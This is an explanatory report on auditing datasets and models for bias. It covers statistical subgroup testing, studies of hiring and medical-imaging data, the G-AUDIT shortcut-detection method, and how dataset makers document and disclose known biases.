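If the auditor compares a small group with a very large one, the small group needs only about half as many people, or 785. But 785 people with a rare combination of attributes are still hard to find. If three independent attributes each apply to 10% of people, all three apply to one person in 1,000, so the dataset would need about 785,000 people to include 785 with all three.

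Testing many groups also produces false alarms. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm in one case out of 20. If a model treated all 59,048 subgroups alike, an auditor who tested each one would still expect about 2,950 false alarms.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but raises the number of people needed per group from about 1,570 to about 6,650. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of all flagged results below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Either way, an auditor who guards against false alarms will miss more real differences. Testing fewer groups reduces this problem, but someone has to choose them, and harm to a group nobody thought of will go unnoticed.

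### A hiring tool that passed on average

A study of real hiring decisions shows how much the result of a bias check depends on the choice of comparison. Pymetrics, an American company, screened job applicants by having them play online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, and the model recommended or rejected each applicant. The company's researchers had pooled the results for all jobs and found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment standards.

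Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths test against the most selected group and the difference was statistically significant. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p the rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

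z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

and the difference is significant if z is at least 1.96.

The pooled figures passed, as before, because the rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times that for white applicants. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and when the researchers did the same, many positions failed.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact, uncorrected | Share with adverse impact, after Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
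|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The positions that failed after correction received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the group selected most often, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

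Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how combined results can hide disparities in individual jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Her example was a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The warehouse selects 70 Black and 50 white applicants, and the finance firm selects 40 Black and 60 white applicants. Each group then has 110 successes in 200 applications, although both jobs fail the four-fifths test. In the actual data, opposite disparities cannot have canceled out this completely, because very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Including positions with little or no disparity probably did more to hide the disparities in other positions.

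Testing each position separately can miss large disparities because each test covers few applicants. If a position recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants and 35 of 60 white applicants, the ratio of the rates is 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold, but z is only 1.64, so the position passes. The results also depend on the choice of correction, which removed most of the apparent problem for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator that picks particular employers to investigate.

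The study measured differences in selection but not whether the selections were mistaken, because the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the games predicted performance at work. They also could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not say why disparities remained even though the company tried to remove bias from each model.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

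Bommasani and colleagues could not check more than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, largely because race was missing for 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and some applicants may have declined to answer. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact.

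Medical studies also often lack the demographic information needed to check for bias. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a review of 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 of the studies included demographic details and an analysis by subgroup.

When data are missing, an auditor can only give a wide range of possible answers unless they make an assumption about the missing data. Suppose 40% of the Black applicants for a job reported their race, and the model recommended half of these. If the model rejected every Black applicant who didn't report their race, it recommended 20% of Black applicants overall. If it recommended all of them, the overall rate is 80%. An auditor who reports 50% is assuming that the model recommended Black applicants at the same rate whether or not they reported their race.

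This assumption can easily be wrong. If employers with something to hide are less willing to collect data on race, the recorded cases will look fairer than the rest. Collecting more applications under the same rules won't narrow the range. The auditor could infer race from other information, but this carries the risks to privacy and accuracy described in the section on social media. The auditor could also ask a random sample of applicants their race and work hard to get answers from all of them.

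### Collections too large to read

Datasets for language and image models are also too large for one person to check in full. C4, a collection of web text made from Common Crawl, contains about 156 billion words and word pieces. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 4,000 years to finish it. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, lists the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images. Viewing them all at one per second, day and night, would take 185 years.

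An auditor can inspect a random sample instead. This works well for measuring common content, such as pages about sport, but poorly for rare content. If a share p of the images is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n images contains no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if a random sample of 10,000 images contains nothing harmful, 0.03% of the dataset could still be harmful. In LAION-5B, that would be about 1.75 million images.

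Auditors of these collections have therefore relied on automatic searches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4 in three ways. They used web addresses to estimate that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, although a server's location does not always match the author's. They also counted how often names of ethnic groups appeared near positive and negative words. Of the words with a clear sentiment near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Finally, they recreated the set of pages that C4's makers had filtered out and found that the list of forbidden words disproportionately removed African American English, as Deas and colleagues later confirmed. An auditor with only the finished dataset could not have discovered this, because the removed pages were no longer in it.

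Counting the words that appear near a group's name is a fast but crude way to check for bias. A news report that condemns an attack on Arabs puts negative words near "Arab", just as an insult does. An auditor can use the counts to choose which passages to check, but someone still has to read those passages to learn what they mean.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a hate-speech classifier to compare captions from an earlier collection of 400 million images with captions from the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2 billion images. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. However, the classifier read only the captions, so it could not detect a degrading picture with a neutral caption. Such classifiers can also be biased themselves, like the ones that flagged harmless tweets in African American English.

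Another search of LAION-5B, for illegal material rather than prejudice, shows what random sampling can miss. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for images of child sexual abuse. He began with entries that LAION's own software had rated as very likely unsafe, and had specialist organizations compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He reported 3,226 suspected cases, or about one image in 1.8 million, and LAION withdrew the dataset. At that rate, a random sample would need about 5.4 million images for a 95% chance of including even one suspected case.

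Digital fingerprints can detect images in a dataset because investigators have already identified those images. No comparable list exists for prejudice, which often lies in a pattern across many records that are each harmless. For example, there is nothing wrong with one photograph of a male engineer, and someone would have to count thousands of photographs to find that women are missing.

Outsiders could run these searches only because both collections were public. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can test only the finished model.

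### Ranking the attributes that were recorded

Since nobody can check everything, auditors need a way to decide what to examine first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called G-AUDIT. Like the Data Bias Profile, it examines the dataset before anyone trains the final model. But it covers any recorded attribute, including technical ones such as the type of camera, and it looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have no real connection with the task. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a model that had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer. The model produced 40% more false positives when such marks were visible.

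An attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it. G-AUDIT scores each attribute separately on these two conditions.

The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is based on mutual information,

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once A is known. Suppose half of a set of skin images come from a cancer clinic, where 40% show a malignant growth, and half from a general clinic, where 10% do. Overall, 25% are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Within the two clinics, the entropy is 0.97 and 0.47 bits, or 0.72 on average. Knowing the clinic therefore removes 0.09 bits, about 11% of the uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 means no more information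 than chance would give and 1 means that the attribute determines the label.

The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. The auditor splits the dataset into several parts, trains a network to predict the attribute on all but one part, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives a prediction Â for each image. The auditor then calculates the mutual information between A and Â.

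The check is more complicated when the label affects what the image looks like, as cancer does, because a network could then guess the attribute just by recognizing the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They left the images unchanged but recorded an imaginary mark more often for malignant growths, and networks "detected" the mark much better than chance. When the researchers measured detectability separately among images with the same label, the score was correctly indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT makes the same adjustment where it applies.

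Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign. They left out images that were missing any attribute.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
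| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size posed the greatest risk. Neither has anything to do with cancer, but both can indicate which camera or clinic produced an image. The researchers had resized all the images to the same size before the test, but the networks could still identify the original size.

The utility scores look tiny, so the researchers estimated how much harm a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an artificial mark that any model could detect and gave it the same utility as the real attribute. They trained a model on these images, then tested it on others where the relationship between the mark and cancer was reversed. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the mark, and the relationship would rarely be completely reversed in a new hospital's data.

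The method also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues examined medical notes for stigmatizing language and found that the doctor's specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, so a model can learn from what hospital staff chose not to measure.

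The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published G-AUDIT, as ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July. In the published version, image height, image width and year are still the highest risks for the skin images, according to the Jerusalem Post.

### What a low score leaves open

The score of 0.000 for skin colour means that, among the images tested, knowing a patient's skin colour gave no information about whether the growth was labelled malignant. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others. Suppose 20% of the growths are malignant among both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, so skin colour has no utility. If the dataset has few images of dark skin, or if cancer looks different on it, a model might find 90% of the cancers on light skin and 50% of those on dark skin, which is an equal opportunity gap of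 40 percentage points.

Label bias could even be the reason that skin colour has a utility of zero. If 30% of the growths on dark skin were malignant and doctors had missed a third of the malignant ones, the recorded rate would be 20%, the same as for light skin. Correcting the labels would raise the utility of skin colour, so the faulty dataset would score better than the corrected one.

Drenkow and colleagues similarly warn that a low score for race or sex in their medical notes results does not rule out unequal performance, because a medical specialty can be a proxy for either. All the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

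A score from one dataset also doesn't apply to another. In the 2023 version, Pavlak and colleagues used a smaller collection of skin images called HAM10000 and ranked skin colour as the second most worrying attribute, after the source of the images.

G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of older men, older women, younger men and younger women. If 30% of growths are malignant among older men and younger women, and 10% among the other two groups, the rate is 20% for each sex and each age group. Age and sex then each have zero utility, although together they are informative about malignancy. An auditor could score pairs and larger combinations, but would soon again have thousands of subgroups to test.

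High scores need interpretation too. Age had the fourth-highest utility in the skin images, but it is a real risk factor for skin cancer, so a doctor might want the model to use it. The calculation doesn't show whether a variable is a legitimate cause or a shortcut, and Drenkow and colleagues say that telling them apart takes expert knowledge.

G-AUDIT's strictest limit is that both scores require recorded values of the attribute. Without them, an auditor can't compare the attribute with the labels or train a network to detect it. For example, a patient's income may affect how early a doctor sees a growth, but G-AUDIT can't score income if no clinic recorded it. Leaving out incomplete records may cause further distortion, because clinics with good records may differ from the rest.

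A recorded attribute sometimes offers a clue to a missing one, as image size did for the camera. But an auditor could not tell from the number alone why image size mattered. The auditor would also need to know that the images came from different clinics that used different equipment, and the people who collected the data are the most likely to know this.

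## Should researchers publish the biases they know about?

Often only the people who made a dataset know why its records look as they do. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have proposed that these people publish what they know alongside the data. For bias, this would mean stating which biases they have measured or have specific reason to expect, how they reached that view, and which uses the dataset is unsuitable for.

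The duty to disclose covers only the biases that a dataset's makers know about. They do not have to find every bias, fix the ones they find, or promise that a model trained on the data will be fair.

### What each format requires

Since the 1990s, medicine's CONSORT guidelines have set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial, including who was eligible to take part, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed similar reporting for collections of text and speech. They cite surveys of two conferences in their field, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

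Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel for datasets of every kind in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018, final version 2021), named after the sheets that come with electronic components. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson at Google worked with 12 of the company's teams to develop structured summaries that cover 31 topics, which they described in *Data Cards* (2022). For health data, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries and published the 29 STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024). *Croissant* (2024) introduced a format for dataset descriptions that programs can read, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extended it to cover fairness and safety.

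| Format | What makers should report that bears on bias |
|---|---|
| Data statement | Why they chose these texts; the age, gender, race, native language and social class of speakers and annotators |
| Datasheet | Groups in the data and their sizes; errors; anything that could lead to unfair treatment; tasks to avoid |
| Data Card | Known correlations, biases and skews; evaluations of fairness; intended uses and risks |
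| STANDING Together | Known or expected bias from collection, measurement and labels; attempts to reduce it; uses to avoid |
| Croissant extension | Limitations, biases and sensitive information |

The data statement has no separate entry for bias. Bender and Friedman expect readers who know who wrote and labelled the texts to work out the likely biases themselves, although the dataset's makers are often better placed to do so. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers about bias directly in their datasheet. After trials with product teams at two technology companies, they reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and spread the ethical questions through the datasheet, because teams were less likely to answer them in a separate section.

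The STANDING Together recommendations come closest to the full proposal. They single out labels with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on one person's discretion or that stand in for something else, as cost did for illness in the hospital algorithm. When dataset makers are unsure whether a limitation matters, Alderman and colleagues want them to disclose it. Eleven of the recommendations apply to dataset users, who should report how the dataset's limitations affect their product and plan how to reduce the risks.

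*StereoTales* (2026), a dataset for studying stereotypes in stories written by language models, has a machine-readable Croissant file that lists testing models for bias as the intended use and recommends against training models on the data. A program that gathers training data could read this warning and skip the dataset, if its developers had built it to check for such warnings.

### A specimen entry

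Bender and Friedman, with help from the dataset's maker, wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. It lists the search terms and reports that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, which was also a main topic of the sexist tweets. A developer who reads this can see that a model might learn to treat the show's name as a sign of sexism. The statement also reports that nothing was known about the 1,065 crowdworkers except where they lived. It contains no error rates or list of unsuitable uses, because the format does not require them. The entry below, for an invented dataset, includes both.

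| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 20,000 public tweets in English from March 2026, each labelled "abusive" or "not abusive". A classifier identified 2,000 of them as African American English. |
| Sampling | The makers searched for 150 insults and kept a random selection of the tweets that contained at least one. Abuse that uses none of these words is missing. About a third of the selected tweets are abusive, compared with 2% of all tweets that month. |
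| Annotators | 48 crowdworkers in the United States, three per tweet, who saw only the text. The majority decided. 37 were white and 3 were Black, and 4 said they knew African American English well. The files include every vote. |
| Known bias | Six reviewers fluent in both dialects re-read 600 random tweets in African American English and 600 in other English. Among tweets they judged harmless, the labels call 118 of 420 (28%) abusive in African American English and 32 of 400 (8%) in other English. Among tweets they judged abusive, the labels miss 9 of 180 (5%) and 20 of 200 (10%). |
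| Expected bias | The labels probably treat friendly uses of insults within a group as abuse, because annotators could not see who was talking to whom. The makers have not measured this. |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating how common abuse is; comparing how abusive different groups are; removing posts without human review. |
| Not checked | Other dialects; errors by the author's sex, age or religion, which the makers did not record; abuse in images; other websites. |

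The figures on dialect would change a user's conclusions. Among the re-read tweets, 48% of those in African American English were labeled abusive, compared with 35% of the others. The reviewers judged 30% and 33% to be abusive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A user who had only the labels would think that speakers of the dialect were more abusive.

The warning about removing posts makes sense because abusive tweets are overrepresented in this dataset. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of abusive tweets and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones. About 85% of the tweets it flags in this dataset would be abusive. Among all tweets, only 2% of which are abusive, about 19% of those it flags would be.

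### The case for disclosure

Anyone who examines a dataset can see some of its limitations, but Alderman and colleagues point out that others are "knowable only to dataset curators". A user of the specimen dataset might guess the search terms from recurring words, but could not tell that the annotators saw only the text. Nor could someone reading a table of blood-oxygen levels tell which device measured them. The device matters because pulse oximeters, which are normally used, overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

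People also reuse datasets for purposes far from the original one. Bender and Friedman illustrate the danger with an invented hospital in the American Midwest that uses local tweets to detect disease outbreaks. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the system, adjusts it for tweets from Abuja and finds that it misses local trends. It misses them because a component from another supplier filters out tweets that are not in English. That component was trained to recognize English on edited American and British text, so it discards most of what people in Abuja write. A statement about the component's training data could have alerted the Nigerian staff before they installed the system, if they had read the documents for every component and seen why this one mattered.

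A third argument is that writing the document makes people think about what they are doing. Pushkarna and colleagues describe two cases. One team had labelled the apparent age and gender of people in 30,000 images. Its Data Card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and internal reviewers asked whether this was acceptable. The team traced the unknowns to the many people who appeared very small in the pictures, and added an explanation. The other team, which was collecting biographies to test translation software, spent about 20 hours on its card. While writing it, the team reconsidered how it had selected the data and agreed on what it meant by gender.

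Both accounts come from the people who designed the format, and neither compares the team with one that wrote no card. In the first case, the useful question came from a reviewer. Still, the cases suggest that teams should start early. The second team found that some comments on its card were about the dataset itself and would have been more useful at the design stage. Gebru and colleagues likewise want dataset makers to read the questions before they collect data.

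Disclosure may also help researchers study groups that are too small in any one dataset. A single clinical trial often includes too few people from a disadvantaged group for a reliable comparison, but researchers can pool trials that report the same details about their participants. Bender and Friedman hope that data statements will similarly show which languages and dialects the whole field has neglected.

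Disclosure takes modest effort by comparison. Bender and Friedman estimate that a data statement takes two to three hours to write once the dataset's makers have the information. Collecting it can take much longer, especially if they have to ask hundreds of annotators about themselves.

### Biases that nobody has noticed

Dataset makers cannot disclose a bias they have not noticed. Gebru and colleagues concede that makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding a bias often requires demographic information that makers do not have. A narrow version of the proposal, covering only known biases, could even reward makers who don't check for bias, because they would have none to disclose.

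The "not checked" line in the specimen removes much of that reward, since makers who checked nothing would have to say so. *Did they answer?* (2021), which presents a dataset of testimony to the US Congress, states for example that "no information was collected" about the annotators' age, gender and race. People in Google's workshops told Pushkarna and colleagues that such "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as the known facts.

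Plain facts about a dataset can also help other people find a bias later. Bender and Friedman describe a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too low. The investigator who explained the error relied partly on knowing that the program's word embedding came from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. Such facts help with biases that an informed reader might suspect, but much less with something like the signal of race in chest X-rays, which surprised even the radiologists.

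### When a completed form reassures falsely

Dataset makers can fill in every field of their documentation and still tell readers very little. *NatCS* (2023), a collection of customer-service conversations, describes its speakers and its annotators in almost the same words, as men and women "from a variety of age ranges". An admitted guess is more useful than a description this vague. The data statement in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of social media comments labelled for aggression, gives the assumption that many of the writers are Indian or Bangladeshi but adds that no data support it.

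Pushkarna and colleagues saw that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, and errors spread from one card to the next. Some people also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers could not tell whether the question did not apply or nobody had looked into it.

A precise number can mislead too. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) measured how often one language model used stereotyped words about Christian and Muslim men and women. They counted a rate above 5% as a problem. All four groups exceeded that rate when the model continued stories, but none did when it wrote personnel memos. A developer could honestly publish either result alone and still mislead readers. The specimen's figure of 28% also depends on the choice of the six reviewers.

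Makers therefore need to publish their method with each result, and someone else needs to check it. Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards" that would record the prompts, settings and scoring behind each test of a model. At Google, each new Data Card initially went to two reviewers who did not know the dataset. Their comments were often too vague to use until Pushkarna and colleagues required them to grade each card on five criteria and give evidence for each grade.

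### Warning instead of repairing

The makers of the specimen dataset know that more than a quarter of its harmless tweets in African American English are mislabelled. Three fluent annotators could relabel all 2,000 tweets in the dialect with 6,000 judgements. That is a tenth of the 60,000 the makers originally bought, so publishing a warning instead of correcting the labels looks like an excuse.

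Bender and Friedman meant data statements to support efforts to reduce bias, not to replace them. They call the statements "critical enabling infrastructure" and compare them to accessible computers, which enable disabled people to do a job but do not make an employer hire them. The STANDING Together recommendations add some pressure to reduce bias, because dataset makers should describe any attempt to do so and users should plan for the risks that remain.

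Some biases also can't be corrected in a way that suits every purpose. The files from the town with the men-only college are accurate but unsuitable for choosing whom to hire, yet a historian studying the college's effects needs them unchanged. The specimen's makers can't use this argument to justify leaving their labels uncorrected, since nobody benefits from having only the faulty ones. They should correct the labels and publish both versions, in line with Alderman and colleagues' advice to provide original data alongside modified data.

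### The risk to those who admit a bias

A company that publishes error rates of 28% and 8% gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while a competitor that measured nothing has no such figures to disclose. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* accepts that disclosure is riskier outside an organization than within it. Bender and Friedman expect some groups to share their data but withhold demographic details, either for fear of bad publicity or to protect the people who contributed.

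Gebru and colleagues asked lawyers to review their questions for dataset makers. They then replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with factual ones, such as whether the people in it had consented and how. Makers can answer the factual questions without giving a legal opinion on their own conduct, although the facts may still be damaging.

Warning people about a known bias can prevent the harm that would lead to a lawsuit. But much of that benefit goes to users and the public, while the maker bears the risk of admitting the bias. Makers are therefore probably least likely to volunteer the worst biases they know about.

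A shared requirement would help, because dataset makers who are honest about biases would no longer stand out. Alderman and colleagues want readers to count missing documentation as a limitation of a dataset. Bender and Friedman recommend that journals and conferences require short data statements, but they also imagine how a strict rule could backfire. Conference organizers might reject papers from poorly represented regions without review because the statements are missing or incomplete, and other researchers might stop making new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman suggest offering mentors and waiting until statements are widely used before setting a standard.

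Fear of liability can also distort the documents. Partnership on AI warns against documentation so long and difficult that it serves only to protect a system's builder. If the specimen's dialect figures appeared on page 70 of such a document, the makers could claim to have disclosed them, but few users would find them.

### Choices that people dispute

Forms can make a disputed choice look like a settled fact. In the specimen, the term "known bias" implies that the six reviewers were right and the crowdworkers wrong, but someone could argue that an insult is abusive in any dialect. The team with the biographies settled on "masculine", "feminine" and "neutral", and used "neutral" for texts about groups of people, but a later user may see only the three categories. People who combine health records from several countries have a similar problem, because categories of race and ethnicity differ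 from place to place. Machine-readable fields make this worse if they leave no room for explanation.

Dataset makers can reduce the problem by recording their reasons and any disagreement. The biography team's card explains why the dataset leaves out non-binary people, so critics can respond to the reasoning. Bender and Friedman's statement on hate speech reports that the expert annotators were chosen for their attitudes to feminism, a contestable choice that would otherwise be much harder to see. A reader who thinks this skewed the experts' labels can compare them with the crowdworkers'.

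Pushkarna and colleagues found that dataset makers had the most trouble answering questions about reasons, because they had to put into words what they had taken for granted. These answers are also the most likely to disappear when makers reduce a document to a checklist.

### Can a program write the documentation?

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of making people reflect on what they are collecting and why. The argument for automation is that careful documentation is difficult at scale. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sites such as Hugging Face now host more than two million models and datasets, and that many contributors lack the capacity to document them carefully. Datasets that change often add to the work, because each change can make the existing documentation inaccurate.

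Zhang and colleagues built a test of how well language models write such documents. They gathered 2,541 models and datasets that each had a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. For each one, a language model picked out the relevant passages, three others each drafted a card, and a larger one merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. On a sample of 100, two human experts rated the merged cards about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for the unmerged drafts. The researchers then gave a range of language models only the research papers and compared the cards they wrote with the merged ones.

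The results showed a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Completeness was measured as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that were also filled in on the new one, so an invented answer counted as much as a true one. In an entry about bias, an invented answer is worse than a blank, because a reader who sees a blank knows to ask.

A more basic limit is that a program that reads a paper cannot report a bias that the makers know about but never wrote down, and such biases are the main reason for asking the makers. The three drafting models wrote very similar entries on ethical considerations, with an average similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources rather than to real agreement.

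The two sides are partly discussing different entries. Pushkarna and colleagues found that programs can often produce statistics more accurately than people, but readers objected strongly to automating some entries, especially those that contain assumptions or reasons. In the specimen, a program could count the tweets in each dialect, calculate the error rates from the reviewers' judgements and update both whenever the dataset changed. It could also add measures such as the Data Bias Profile. The makers would still have to explain why they searched for insults, what they expect to be wrong and what they did not check. If the sources don't contain an answer, the program should leave the entry blank and send the makers a question.

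## Are known biases disclosed in practice, and what does the law require?

For most datasets, the makers decide whether to disclose bias. On the sharing site Hugging Face, they can attach a dataset card, a page that describes the data. The site's official guidance, *Dataset Cards*, calls it "a good idea" to mention potential biases but does not require it. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure, but the new laws deal more with what datasets contain than with bias.

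### Cards on Hugging Face

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty, so 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any content.

Documented datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most popular had every section of the recommended template filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. This doesn't show that good documentation attracts users, because well-funded groups may produce both popular datasets and complete cards, or makers may improve a card once people start asking questions.

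Even popular datasets' cards contained little about bias. The card template covers bias in a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", along with social impact and other limitations. Across the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, this section made up 2.1% of the card text, compared with 70% for descriptions of the dataset and its structure.

When makers did write the section, it averaged 98 words, and some entries were useful. In one card, the makers warned that they had collected posts by searching for chosen keywords and user names, which restricted what the dataset covered. In another, the makers warned only that users might encounter the social biases of the time, which gives a developer nothing to test or correct. Yang and colleagues found the sections by searching for their exact titles, so they would have missed warnings under other headings.

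### Papers about datasets

Makers may also disclose a bias in a research paper. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 602 papers about mainly popular datasets on Hugging Face for the 30 fields of Croissant, the machine-readable format introduced in the previous section. For 102 of the papers, at least three people rated each extracted field against the text, and the researchers settled disagreements. Nobody checked the results for the other 500.

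On average, the papers documented 64% of the fields. That figure includes basic items such as the dataset's name, which every paper gave. Documentation of the fields most relevant to bias varied much more.

| Field | Papers checked by people (102) | Papers read only by the model (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Quality of the annotations | 67% | 43% |
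| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| When the data were collected | 26% | 21% |
| How the makers handled missing data | 13% | 5% |

About 53% of the 602 papers mentioned known biases. Authors acknowledged limitations in general much more often. Fewer than half of the papers described their annotators. Readers of the rest could not judge whether the labels might reflect a prejudice the annotators shared, although some of those datasets may not have had human annotators.

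The difference between the two columns has at least two possible causes. The researchers chose the 102 papers by hand, so they may have chosen better-documented ones. The people who checked these papers could also add statements the model had missed. Neither column measures the quality of a disclosure, because one sentence about "subjective" labels counts as much as a table of error rates for each dialect.

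Conference organizers can demand more. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required all dataset submissions in 2026 to include a Croissant file with the fields on responsible AI. A shared rule like this would keep makers who disclose biases honestly from standing out, but it also creates work. When the organizers surveyed authors after accepting papers for the 2025 conference, 16% reported difficulties with their submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating the file.

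Arda and colleagues offer their software for producing a first draft. The best system they tested scored 0.71 out of 1 for accuracy across the 30 fields. But even a perfect system would leave the bias entry blank for nearly half of these papers, which contain nothing about bias.

### Medical imaging competitions

Organizers of medical imaging competitions release a dataset and rank the programs that researchers submit. Other researchers then reuse the data for years. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) had 30 people review the documentation for 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023.

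The organizers reported the sex distribution of the patients for 30% of the tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution for only 5%. For 41% of the tasks they did not describe the study population at all, and for 74% they did not report how much the annotators' judgements varied. A developer using one of these datasets would often be unable to tell from its documentation whether it included enough women or older patients for a comparison.

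Information about equipment was also missing for 43% of the tasks. Without it, an auditor cannot directly test for shortcuts like those in the skin images.

Organizers reported the data's country of origin more often. About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States and 1% used data from Africa. North America's share was 15.9 times its share of the world's population. Readers can see this imbalance even if nobody labels it a bias, which supports the argument that plain facts about a dataset can help other people find its faults.

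These figures cover only what organizers reported, and they may have known more. Some hospitals, for example, may have recorded every patient's sex but left it out of the documentation to protect privacy or save time. Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by examining the data, but access is uneven. Although 81% of the datasets were nominally public, 38% required registration and 20% required the organizers' approval.

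### What AI companies disclose

The largest training collections belong to companies that rarely release them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company disclosed in enough detail. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

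Companies were most secretive about their training data. They earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired it and 15% for describing its properties, which cover its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can access or replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned no points for properties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but disclosed only one of these properties, the data's size.

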